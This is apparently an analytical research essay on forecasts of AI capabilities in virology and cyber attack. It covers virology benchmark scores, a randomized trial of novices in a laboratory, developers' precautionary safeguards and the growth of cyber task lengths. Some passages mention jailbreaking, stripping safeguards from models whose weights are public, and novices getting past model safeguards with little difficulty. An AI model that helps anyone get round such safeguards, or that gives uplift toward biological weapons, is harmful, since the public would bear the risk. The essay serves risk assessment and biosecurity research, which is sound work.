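The baseline of 0.3% already depends on when the experts expected the milestone. By the formula from the first section, if the risk is 1.5% with the milestone and 0.3% overall, the milestone has at most a 20% chance of arriving in time. The chance is that high only if the risk without the milestone is zero, and it falls to about 8% if that risk is 0.2%. These figures are rough because group medians, unlike one person's forecasts, do not have to satisfy the formula. But they are consistent with a group that thought success by early 2026 was unlikely.

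When FRI asked the experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus, the median risk estimate was 1.25%, slightly below the 1.5% for the VCT. This is odd, because taken literally it means the experts were more worried by a high score on a troubleshooting test than by real uplift for half of all non-experts. The difference is small and may be noise. Some experts may also have thought that a model good enough to match the virologists would help with more than influenza. But several scenarios produced increases of about the same size, so it seems likely that many respondents were reacting to the general idea of dangerous AI and could not distinguish finely between its forms. If so, the survey is better evidence that experts thought capable AI would raise the risk severalfold than that they thought a high score on this particular test would raise it by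 1.2 percentage points.

Luca Righetti, one of the study's co-authors, reached a similar increase by another method. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), he broke the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group into six quantities, including how many people have the relevant training, what share of them could make a virus, and what share would try. He estimated that if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesize influenza and helped attackers plan, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

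The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because Righetti worked on both projects, drew on data from a forecasting survey, and had FRI's help with the reviewers' forecasts. His estimate was also very uncertain: his 90% range for the risk with AI ran from 0.15% to 13%. The low end was no higher than his central estimate without AI, so the range is consistent with AI making no difference.

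### What safeguards would change

FRI also asked the experts how far adding two kinds of precaution would lower the risk in the influenza scenarios, in which AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to make the virus. Under the first, AI companies would have to keep the weights of their most advanced models private, because anyone with enough skill can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. They would also have to protect the models against jailbreaking, the use of tricks to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Under the second, major economies would require makers of custom genetic material, such as DNA, to screen customers and orders for anything suspicious.

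With both kinds of measure in place, the median expert's forecast for the 50% scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. In the 10% scenario, the measures also brought the forecast back close to the baseline.

The experts gave the 0.4% forecast for the influenza scenario. Because the study's abstract gives it shortly after the 1.5%, it is easy to mistake for the risk that remains once AI has matched the virologists and the safeguards are in place. The experts might have given a similar answer for the VCT, since their two unmitigated forecasts were close, though a model that helps with many viruses could be harder to contain than one that helps with influenza. The 0.4% is also conditional on governments having passed the screening laws and every frontier developer keeping its weights private. An expert who doubted either would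 have to put the actual risk between 0.4% and 1.25%.

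## April 2025: the virology milestone had already been reached

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the VCT in April 2025, about two months after FRI's survey closed. The forecasters had not seen either of the scores their answers depended on, the best AI system's and the best virology team's. SecureBio itself had not expected models to outperform individual virologists already, or the virologists to do so badly.

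### How SecureBio built the test

SecureBio wanted to measure the kind of advice that a researcher gets from a more experienced colleague when an experiment fails, much of which isn't in textbooks. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the organization recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and almost six years on average. Sixty-eight of them submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work about what went wrong or what to do next.

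Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, and neither they nor the writers knew who the others were. SecureBio also tested the questions on non-experts and dropped any they could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image. The web-search filter probably made the test harder for language models too, since they learn largely from web text. SecureBio left out general laboratory methods and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

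For the human baseline, virologists could use the internet and answered only questions that matched their declared specialties. This restriction favored them, because a model has to answer questions from the whole field.

The AI company Reflection ran a later edition of the test on its own model, and its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the recommended format. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one.

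### What the virologists and the models scored

The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, and it did better than 94% of the virologists when SecureBio compared it with each of them on the same questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and did better than 81%. An older model, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 33.6% and did better than 75%.

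o3 scored nearly twice as high as the experts, but this exaggerates the difference in knowledge because the test gives no partial credit. Suppose a question has six statements and every judgment is independent. Someone who judges 78% of statements correctly will get about 23% of questions right, and someone who judges 87% correctly will get about 43%. Those figures are close to the actual scores, so o3 may have been only about nine percentage points more accurate than the average virologist on each judgment. That gap still matters, because one wrong judgment about a failed experiment can waste weeks.

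The survey's condition was matching the best of five teams, whose members can correct each other and cover each other's gaps, so beating individual virologists did not meet it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested teams only after its survey showed how much weight experts gave this threshold. Working with SecureBio, it found that o3 could match the top-performing team.

### Ignorance of the present, and of virologists

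Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first model to beat the median virologist. Google released it in February 2024, ten months before the survey opened, but nobody knew it had reached this level because nobody had run the comparison. If FRI had asked when AI would beat a typical virologist on this test, the correct answer would have been that it already had. An expert who answered 2031 would have been wrong by seven years, even if she understood perfectly how fast AI was improving.

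Virologists were badly placed to notice that models had reached this milestone. After building the test, SecureBio asked some of the test's participants whether a model that matched them on such problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but all said they were not currently using language models in their work.

The team threshold is harder to date. OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024, as the survey opened. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) puts o1 ahead of 89% of the virologists, and TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a public tracker of test results, lists o1's score as 35%. FRI established that o3 reached the best team's level, but not whether o1 already had. If the best team scored 35% or less, the milestone arrived before most respondents had answered. If it scored about the same as o3, the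 best released model was still about nine points short when the survey began.

In the second case, more of the miss could come from misjudging future progress. A forecaster in January 2025 who knew o1's score and the best team's score of about 44% would have put the milestone after 2030 only if she expected gains of less than 1.5 points a year. At three points a year, she would have predicted the end of 2027, and at six, the middle of 2026. The survey's median date was at least 5.7 years too late, so knowing the two scores would have removed a little over half of the miss if she expected three points a year and about four-fifths if she expected six. The rest would be error about the speed of progress.

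In *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, running each benchmark ten times. The best score on the VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold over that period, with o3 reaching twice the experts' score. The average gain was more than ten points a year, so six points a year would have been a cautious guess, although the average includes o3's own gain.

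But the forecaster in this example knows how well the best team did, and the real respondents had to guess. They could reasonably have assumed that leading virologists would answer most questions in their own field correctly. If an expert guessed that the best team scored 75%, a model that started at 35% and gained six points a year would not catch up until 2031. This is close to what the survey's respondents predicted, and an expert could arrive at it without misjudging AI. Without the respondents' guesses at the two scores, nobody can tell how many underestimated the models and how many overestimated virologists.

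AI also needed newer technology to match the best team than to pass the median virologist. In late 2024, companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro had passed the median virologist before then, so a forecaster did not have to foresee reasoning models to know that AI was ahead of typical individuals. The model known to have matched the best team, o3, was a reasoning model. Justen found that extended reasoning usually raised scores on biology tests, while prompting a model to reason step by step made little difference. A forecaster who missed the importance of reasoning models could therefore have been wrong about when AI would match the best team, though probably by months or a few years.

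### Agreement with experts

A correct answer on the VCT is one that a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying what their colleagues agree on, and that leading models are surprisingly good at it. Its explanation is that the models have learned the views of many specialists from their training text. If so, a high score shows that a model can reproduce the beliefs virologists share, including any that are wrong.

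The consensus answer is usually the useful one for someone with a failed experiment. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account recalls that he and his fellow doctoral students would take their results to several colleagues with experience of different techniques. A model that has absorbed the consensus can save a researcher from having to consult them. The team comparison also partly answers the objection, because virologists working together can pool their knowledge too, and o3 still did about as well as the best of five teams.

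The low human average also raises doubts about the answer key, since virologists so often disagree with it. Some of the official answers may be mistaken or reflect the habits of particular laboratories. Random mistakes in the key would lower everyone's score and would not put the models ahead. Mistakes could help the models only if the same ones were common in the models' training text. That is possible, since the key and the training text both come from virologists. But SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which models consistently gave answers that differed from the key.

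Results on other tests suggest that models had caught up with biologists by early 2025, though their margin on the VCT was unusually large. Justen found that several models matched or exceeded experts on other difficult tests, including graduate-level biology questions and DNA cloning problems. However, AI Frontiers reports that models scored slightly below experts on two tests of laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3 scored 78% on ProtocolQA, against the experts' 79%, and its o4-mini scored 34% on BioLP-bench, against 38%. A forecaster who had seen all these results would have been confident that models were near expert level in biology, but less sure that they were far above it.

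### Advice and work

The VCT measures the quality of one answer to one well-described problem. In his talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (2025), Bryce Cai of SecureBio calls the test "pretty limited" for this reason. A person in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately, follow the advice, and ask again if it fails.

A novice may be unable to describe the problem. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models can bring a beginner to the point where expert advice becomes necessary. The test covers problems that virologists think most people could not solve without experienced guidance. SecureBio's reply is plausible for the parts of the work that people can learn by reading, but weaker for physical skills, where a beginner may not realise that her own technique caused the failure.

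In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) argue that a poor score on a biology test is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous. Tests on a computer leave out manual skill and laboratory access, which sceptics often regard as the main obstacles.

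Ho and Berg nevertheless consider the VCT substantially more informative than other common tests, because it targets unwritten practical knowledge. In ProtocolQA, by comparison, a model must find errors that the test's designers inserted into published protocols, and a real attacker could read the correct version. They also point out that some unwritten knowledge is not manual skill. A good VCT score should therefore make a sceptic who thinks such knowledge is the main barrier somewhat less sceptical, even if it doesn't show whether a novice can carry out the steps.

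AI Frontiers goes much further, claiming that publicly available models increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude". It argues that a few hundred people from top virology programmes have the relevant skills now, and that AI could give those skills to hundreds of millions. But this treats access to advice as the skill itself, and assumes that the new users could obtain materials and a laboratory as easily as virologists can. FRI's experts, who had to consider the whole route to an epidemic, estimated a fivefold increase in risk if AI matched the best team.

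In February 2026, nearly a year after SecureBio published the test, its *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) still called the relation between test performance and real-world risk an open question, and made it a priority for the organisation's work in 2026. By then, a laboratory trial had begun to provide direct evidence about novices.

### Scores after o3

Later models removed any doubt about whether o3's result was a fluke. The first two scores below come from the period already discussed.

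| Model | Date | Score on the full VCT |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |

The dates are release dates, except for GPT-5.5, which SecureBio tested before its release with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. GPT-5.5 did better than every virologist who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol also beat every expert on the VCT and on three other tests of biological knowledge. The 54% is GPT-5.6 Sol's score without Codex, OpenAI's software for running a model as an agent.

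Progress was slower after o3. The best score rose by about 10 points in the following 14 months, after rising by about 9 in the four months between o1 and o3. A likely reason is that the remaining questions are harder, though errors in the VCT's answer key may also contribute. Justen found that scores on several older biology tests had levelled off well below 100%, and suspected errors in the questions. But if a tenth of the VCT's official answers were wrong, a perfect virologist would still score about 90%, so errors would have to be much more common than that to stop progress near 54%.

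SecureBio issued a revised edition with 279 questions in July 2026. Reflection used the 107 text-only questions in this edition to compare 13 open-weight models. Experts averaged 21.1%. The best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, Reflection's own Beam scored 52%, and at least six of the 13 scored above 50%, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. These scores are not comparable with those in the table, because they exclude the 172 questions with images. But they show that getting expert-level advice on written virology problems no longer requires using a company's own service, where the company can block requests or close accounts.

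### Precautions without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections reserved for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use biological or similar weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. Ho and Berg report that the company called the decision "precautionary and provisional" and said it could no longer clearly rule out the danger.

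Developers also used tests other than the VCT, some of which were harder to interpret. In one trial, Anthropic compared plans for acquiring biological weapons written with Claude Opus 4 to plans written with the internet alone. The plans written with the model scored 2.53 times as high, and the threshold for concern was five times. Ho and Berg point out that the internet group had scored 25%, and five times that would be 125%. Unless the scale ran past 100%, no model could have reached the threshold. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in taking precautions, because the danger remained plausible given the evidence.

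OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use software on a person's behalf. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Under OpenAI's safety framework, this classification requires extra safeguards. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent had this capability and was acting as a precaution.

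Both decisions show why the timing of the forecasts mattered, though neither confirms that AI gives novices real uplift. Fifteen months passed between the release of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's decision. A model that beats the median virologist on a written test does not necessarily meet either company's threshold, but developers would have had reason to investigate further if they had known of that result in early 2024. AI Frontiers notes that safeguards can take months to build, since a company has to decide what a model should refuse, train it to refuse, and test the result. If a company starts this work only after someone has measured the capability, the public may already have had access to it for a year or more.

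Developers have since become better at measuring what their models can already do. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no published information on biological risk testing from four of the eight companies they examined, including xAI and DeepSeek. Mueller and Donoughe report that by February 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had cited SecureBio's tests in documents accompanying major releases or in their risk frameworks. Experts surveyed today could at least be given the current scores.

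Safeguards remain uneven across models. After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release in June 2026, SecureBio found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

Developers also use different standards to decide whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI ask whether a model could give a novice serious help. Reflection compares its model with those already available to download. By that standard, its *Beam Model Technical Report* rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", even though Beam scored more than twice as high as the experts on the text-only virology questions. The rating may well be correct, because one more model adds little risk when several equally good ones are already available. But if every developer used this standard, each could release a slightly better model than the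 last and rate its risk as Limited, no matter how far models had advanced overall.

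## 2025 to 2026: forecasters expected too much from AI in a real laboratory

By April 2025 a model could explain a failed virology experiment better than most virologists, but nobody knew whether a beginner could make much use of the explanation. That summer Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested this by putting novices in a laboratory for eight weeks, half of them with AI and half without. FRI asked superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results, and most of them expected AI to help far more than it did.

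### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

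Every participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff trained them in safety and gave them a general lesson on using language models, then left them to work out which methods and materials they needed. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks approximate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site decided in advance that its main measure would be the share of participants who completed all three. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

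Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 without it. The results for each task, most of them from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, look somewhat better for AI:

| Task | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
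| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement (extra) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The clearest gain was in cell culture, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without. That difference is statistically significant on its own, but Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so it is suggestive evidence at best. They also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. But those 21 results are far from independent, because someone who fails an early step can't complete the later ones.

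### What nine completions can rule out

If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have been ahead, at 7.8%. Active Site also notes that one or two lucky participants can change the headline result.

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. The designers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, a difference that 75 people per group would have been more than enough to detect. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

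The trial is more informative about AI's effect in percentage points. A standard calculation from the nine completions gives a 95% interval of about −10 to +7 points. AI could therefore have doubled a novice's chances, because only one person in fifteen succeeded without it and doubling that rate adds only about 7 points. But AI very probably didn't add 15 points.

To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to trust it less than the main result. It is still probably the best single estimate of the effect, and it suggests a modest benefit.

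### What the forecasters had expected

FRI surveyed 77 people before the results were in. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these median forecasts for completing all three core tasks:

| Group | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The medians of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the other two groups.

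If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes less than once in a million trials. At the superforecasters' 16%, it would happen about once in 280. Both forecasts of the success rate with AI were clearly too high, but the forecasts' implied ratios of success with AI to success without it fit the trial much better. Going from 12% to 27% multiplies the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the trial's confidence interval. The virologists were furthest from the result in both columns, yet their medians imply a ratio of 1.33, almost exactly what the pooled model estimates for the three core tasks (1.32). Dividing one group median by another is rough, since no single virologist need have given both answers. But it suggests that the virologists' main mistake was about novices without AI, whom they expected to succeed more than four times as often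 as they did.

The trial's designers also expected too much from AI. They had assumed from pilot work that it would help most with molecular cloning, raising the success rate from 58.5% to 85.5%. Cloning was the only task on which the AI group did slightly worse, and fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded at it.

The superforecasters came closest. Ten of the 15 most accurate respondents were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts, and none was a virologist. FRI warns that the groups were small and that one noisy result can't settle whether forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the subject. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant. When FRI resampled the respondents, the order of the three groups held in more than 75% of the samples, so the order may well be right but is far from certain.

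Superforecasters also gave lower forecasts than experts on AI in the 2022 tournament, where the experts did better. A group that tends to expect less change will look skilled whenever little happens. Two contests with opposite outcomes are not enough to separate that tendency from good judgment.

### Too slow on scores, too fast on help

The same kinds of people thus erred in opposite directions within a year. FRI's respondents in the winter of 2024–25 predicted that AI would succeed on the virology test years later than it did, while those surveyed in the second half of 2025 expected too much from AI in the laboratory. The two panels were not identical, but FRI drew both from superforecasters and people who knew biology or biosecurity.

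For the virology test, respondents had to guess how fast models would improve. The laboratory trial used models that were already on sale or about to be, so its forecasters did not have to predict future progress. They misjudged how much those models helped and how capable the people using them were.

Overestimating human ability could explain part of both errors. Respondents who overrated virologists would have expected AI to take years to match them. Someone who thinks 12% of novices can complete the laboratory tasks unaided will also overestimate the rate with AI. Had the respondents known the true unaided rate was 6.6%, and still expected AI to multiply it by 2.25, they would have forecast about 15% with AI instead of 27%. That removes a little over half of the error. The rest comes from overestimating how much AI helps, or from chance in a small trial.

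The number of steps also matters, because errors multiply across steps in a way they don't when forecasting a single test score. To complete the core sequence, a novice had to succeed at three tasks. If the tasks are independent and a forecaster's estimate of the chance of success at each is 1.5 times too high, the estimate for all three is 3.4 times too high. Hong and colleagues add that forecasters also overestimate treatment effects in social-science experiments on average, so some of the error may have little to do with AI.

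The virology result may also have raised the forecasts directly. SecureBio had published it by the time of the second survey, and respondents may have assumed that a model that beats virologists on a written test would greatly help beginners. This is a guess, because nobody asked them. A reader who had learned from the first survey to expect more from AI than the experts did would have made the second set of forecasts less accurate by raising them.

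### The same generation of models on a computer

The trial's result is more surprising when compared with a study that Scale AI ran with SecureBio. That study's participants were also novices and used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, but they did all of the work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times.

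On the virology test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts scored 22%. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds took the written tests, alternating between working with AI and without it. Ten is a small sample, even if each person answered many questions, but the effect is too large to dismiss for that reason.

Two details help to reconcile this with the laboratory results. First, novices using AI often did worse than the models alone. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the models scored 60.5% by themselves and novices using them scored 42.2%. Some of the models' ability was therefore lost before any laboratory work began. Second, AI gave no advantage on one set of tasks, a long virology design problem for which the researchers had given every participant the key published paper. They suspect that this removed the need to search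 the literature, where AI would have helped. Active Site's internet group had eight weeks to find good sources, so AI's advantage in finding them may have shrunk there too.

The laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers, but ordinary users could apparently get much of the same help as its participants, at least in 2025. In the computer study, almost 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

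In trials, AI also helped trained biologists with written work. In one trial, described in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, people with doctorates in biology scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, although graders judged none of the plans fully viable. In a 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4.5, experts with AI did about twice as well on a written virology task as experts without it. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), calls the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed and suggests that the amount of uplift may depend on how much the user already knows. That seems likely, since an expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. But nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with experts, so we can't assume the Active Site result applies to them.

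The few other hands-on laboratory studies have been small or short. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees attempted a routine three-day task with bacteria. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with the internet alone. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about one time in four. The observations may be more useful than the counts. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio kept telling people to press a red button that their machines did not have. The researchers solved this by switching to o1, but its answers were so long that participants lost time reading them.

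### Do tests overstate the danger, or was the trial too early?

The trial can be read as evidence that tests exaggerate practical danger, because a novice may not describe a problem as well as the experts who write the test questions. Joe Torres, the trial's senior author, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. Heavier use of the models did not predict success in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check.

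Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those with only the internet became more convinced that it would have helped. The internet group was in much the same position as FRI's respondents, who had seen how well models did on tests but had to imagine using them at a lab bench.

The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some respects. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. Someone working alone would have to find the laboratory and materials and combine the tasks themselves, and the 5% success rate does not measure how many people could do that.

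The other reading is that the trial measured models that are now out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the cloning task. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting the materials right, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

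Much of what had looked like poor manual skill was therefore the result of bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with the badly written prompts that novices often produce. The 41% may overstate the participants' manual skill, though. People who chose correctly despite poor advice may have been more careful or better informed than the rest, which would also have helped them at the bench.

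SecureBio researchers Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also doubt that inexperience was ever much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on would-be attackers lacking those skills. The cell-culture result gives this some support, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to keep human cells alive within eight weeks. The virus-production result supports it less, since only 18% succeeded even with AI, and the reanalysis of the cloning task does not explain why.

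METR (2026) published reflections by one of the trial's authors, who thinks it was reasonable that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. But he warns that trials like this may understate what models can do in the world, because users are still learning and it can take months for others to build useful tools on top of a new model. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

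On balance, the trial is good evidence against inferring a novice's abilities from a model's test score, but fairly weak evidence about what a novice could do with the models of late 2026. The mistakes in the cloning task were about facts and sequences, where models have been improving fastest. It is unknown whether better advice would also help with the manual work.

### Forecasts for a repeat

Three months after the first survey, FRI told its respondents the trial's result and asked them to forecast the result of a repeat with newer models. Sixty-five of the 77 answered. They had become slightly less worried about epidemics, and most had cut their forecasts for the AI group. The median forecast was that 7% of that group would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. The middle half of respondents gave between 6% and 7.5% for 2026.

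In a group of 77 people, each success adds 1.3 percentage points, so the middle half of the forecasts differed by only about one successful participant. The respondents agreed surprisingly closely for such a noisy measure. The 5.2% from 2025 has a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13%, so a repeat with the same models could easily land outside the respondents' range. The Forecasting Research Institute had shown them each other's forecasts as well as the result, which may have drawn them together more than the evidence justified.

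Respondents also expected slow progress, with a gain of only four points over the four years to 2030. The reanalysis of the cloning task allows a rough check of this. Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. If newer models had led all 60 to the right materials and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. If the same share of those 25 as of the original 12 had gone on to complete the other core tasks, about eight would have finished all three, or 11% of the group. On these assumptions, correcting one kind of mistake would be enough to reach the level that respondents expected in 2030. The assumptions are generous, for the reason already given about the 41%, so the true effect is probably smaller. But the calculation also leaves out any improvement in the other tasks. Respondents who had just seen that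 they had overestimated AI may have corrected too far.

No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have reported results by early November 2026. That month OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data, but these test what an AI agent can do on a computer, not what a person can do with its help. The main obstacle to another trial is staffing. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading biology benchmarks, but it took a team of four more than a year. METR's author would like to see such trials twice a year. The design also works outside biology. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomized trial with 157 participants that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September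 2025 and January 2026.

A repeat of the same size could detect a jump to 25% or 30%, which would show that the respondents had again underestimated the pace of progress. It would probably be too small to confirm the progress they expect. Distinguishing an 11% success rate from 6.6% with 80% power, using a one-sided test as Active Site did, would take roughly 500 people in each group.

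## 2025 to 2026: cyber attack and persuasion against expectation

In biology, forecasters underestimated AI's performance on a written test and overestimated it in a laboratory. Forecasts about cyber attack and persuasion might show whether the underestimation extends beyond biology, but far fewer people recorded any. The few forecasts of cyber capability mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Nobody seems to have published a forecast about persuasion that can now be checked against results.

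### A hacking test and a company's risk ratings

The best record of cyber forecasts comes from a survey that AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, at almost the same time as FRI's virology survey. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents. AI Digest recruited most of them through X and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Such a group seems more likely than most to overestimate AI.

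Forecasters in the survey predicted the best AI score by the end of 2025 on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions. The fastest human team on each task had taken between two minutes and 25 hours. The median forecast was 62%, and the actual best score was 82%. Because the question had a fixed date, the bias towards early arrivals cannot explain the underestimate.

The forecast was too low partly because forecasters did not know what existing models could already do, as with the virology test. The survey materials gave the best existing score as 35%. The US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, but Binksmith and his co-organisers did not know that. The median forecast was 27 points above the 35% score. Adding the same gain to 45% gives 72%, so the outdated score accounts for about half of the error.

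Epoch AI looked for the remaining reasons in the few dozen explanations that respondents wrote. Some respondents called Cybench hard and did not project the existing trend forward. Others thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that does well on Cybench looks dangerous. Those respondents were predicting what companies would publish, and they may have expected the models to do better than the published scores.

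The median forecast was closer on the survey's four other benchmarks than on Cybench, and on one of them it was too high. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, which helped to run the survey, expected fast progress on every benchmark. This helped them do well on Cybench compared with other respondents, but AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their worst results came on two other benchmarks where they had predicted too much progress.

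AI Digest also asked about OpenAI's risk ratings for its models, which at the time were Low, Medium, High and Critical. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cyber rating would rise from Low to Medium by the end of 2025, a 65% chance that the rating for model autonomy would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for biological and similar weapons would rise from Medium to High. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. If the probabilities were right and the events unrelated, all three would happen about one time in nine, so this result is weak evidence that the forecasts were too low.

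It may be weaker still. OpenAI rewrote its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the weapons question unresolved because the new category was different. Excluding that question leaves two events that happened, both of which respondents had thought more likely than not.

### How long a task can be

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. One of its measures is the length of hacking task that a model would complete 80% of the time, which AISI estimates from the model's successes and failures on a set of self-contained problems. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. A curve through the best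 models of each period shows how long this length takes to double.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or growth by a factor of almost six a year. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had "substantially exceeded" both trends.

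Progress may have sped up less over the winter than the change from eight months to 4.7 suggests. The February figure covers only the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. If the November figure covered a longer period, the different starting dates explain some of the change.

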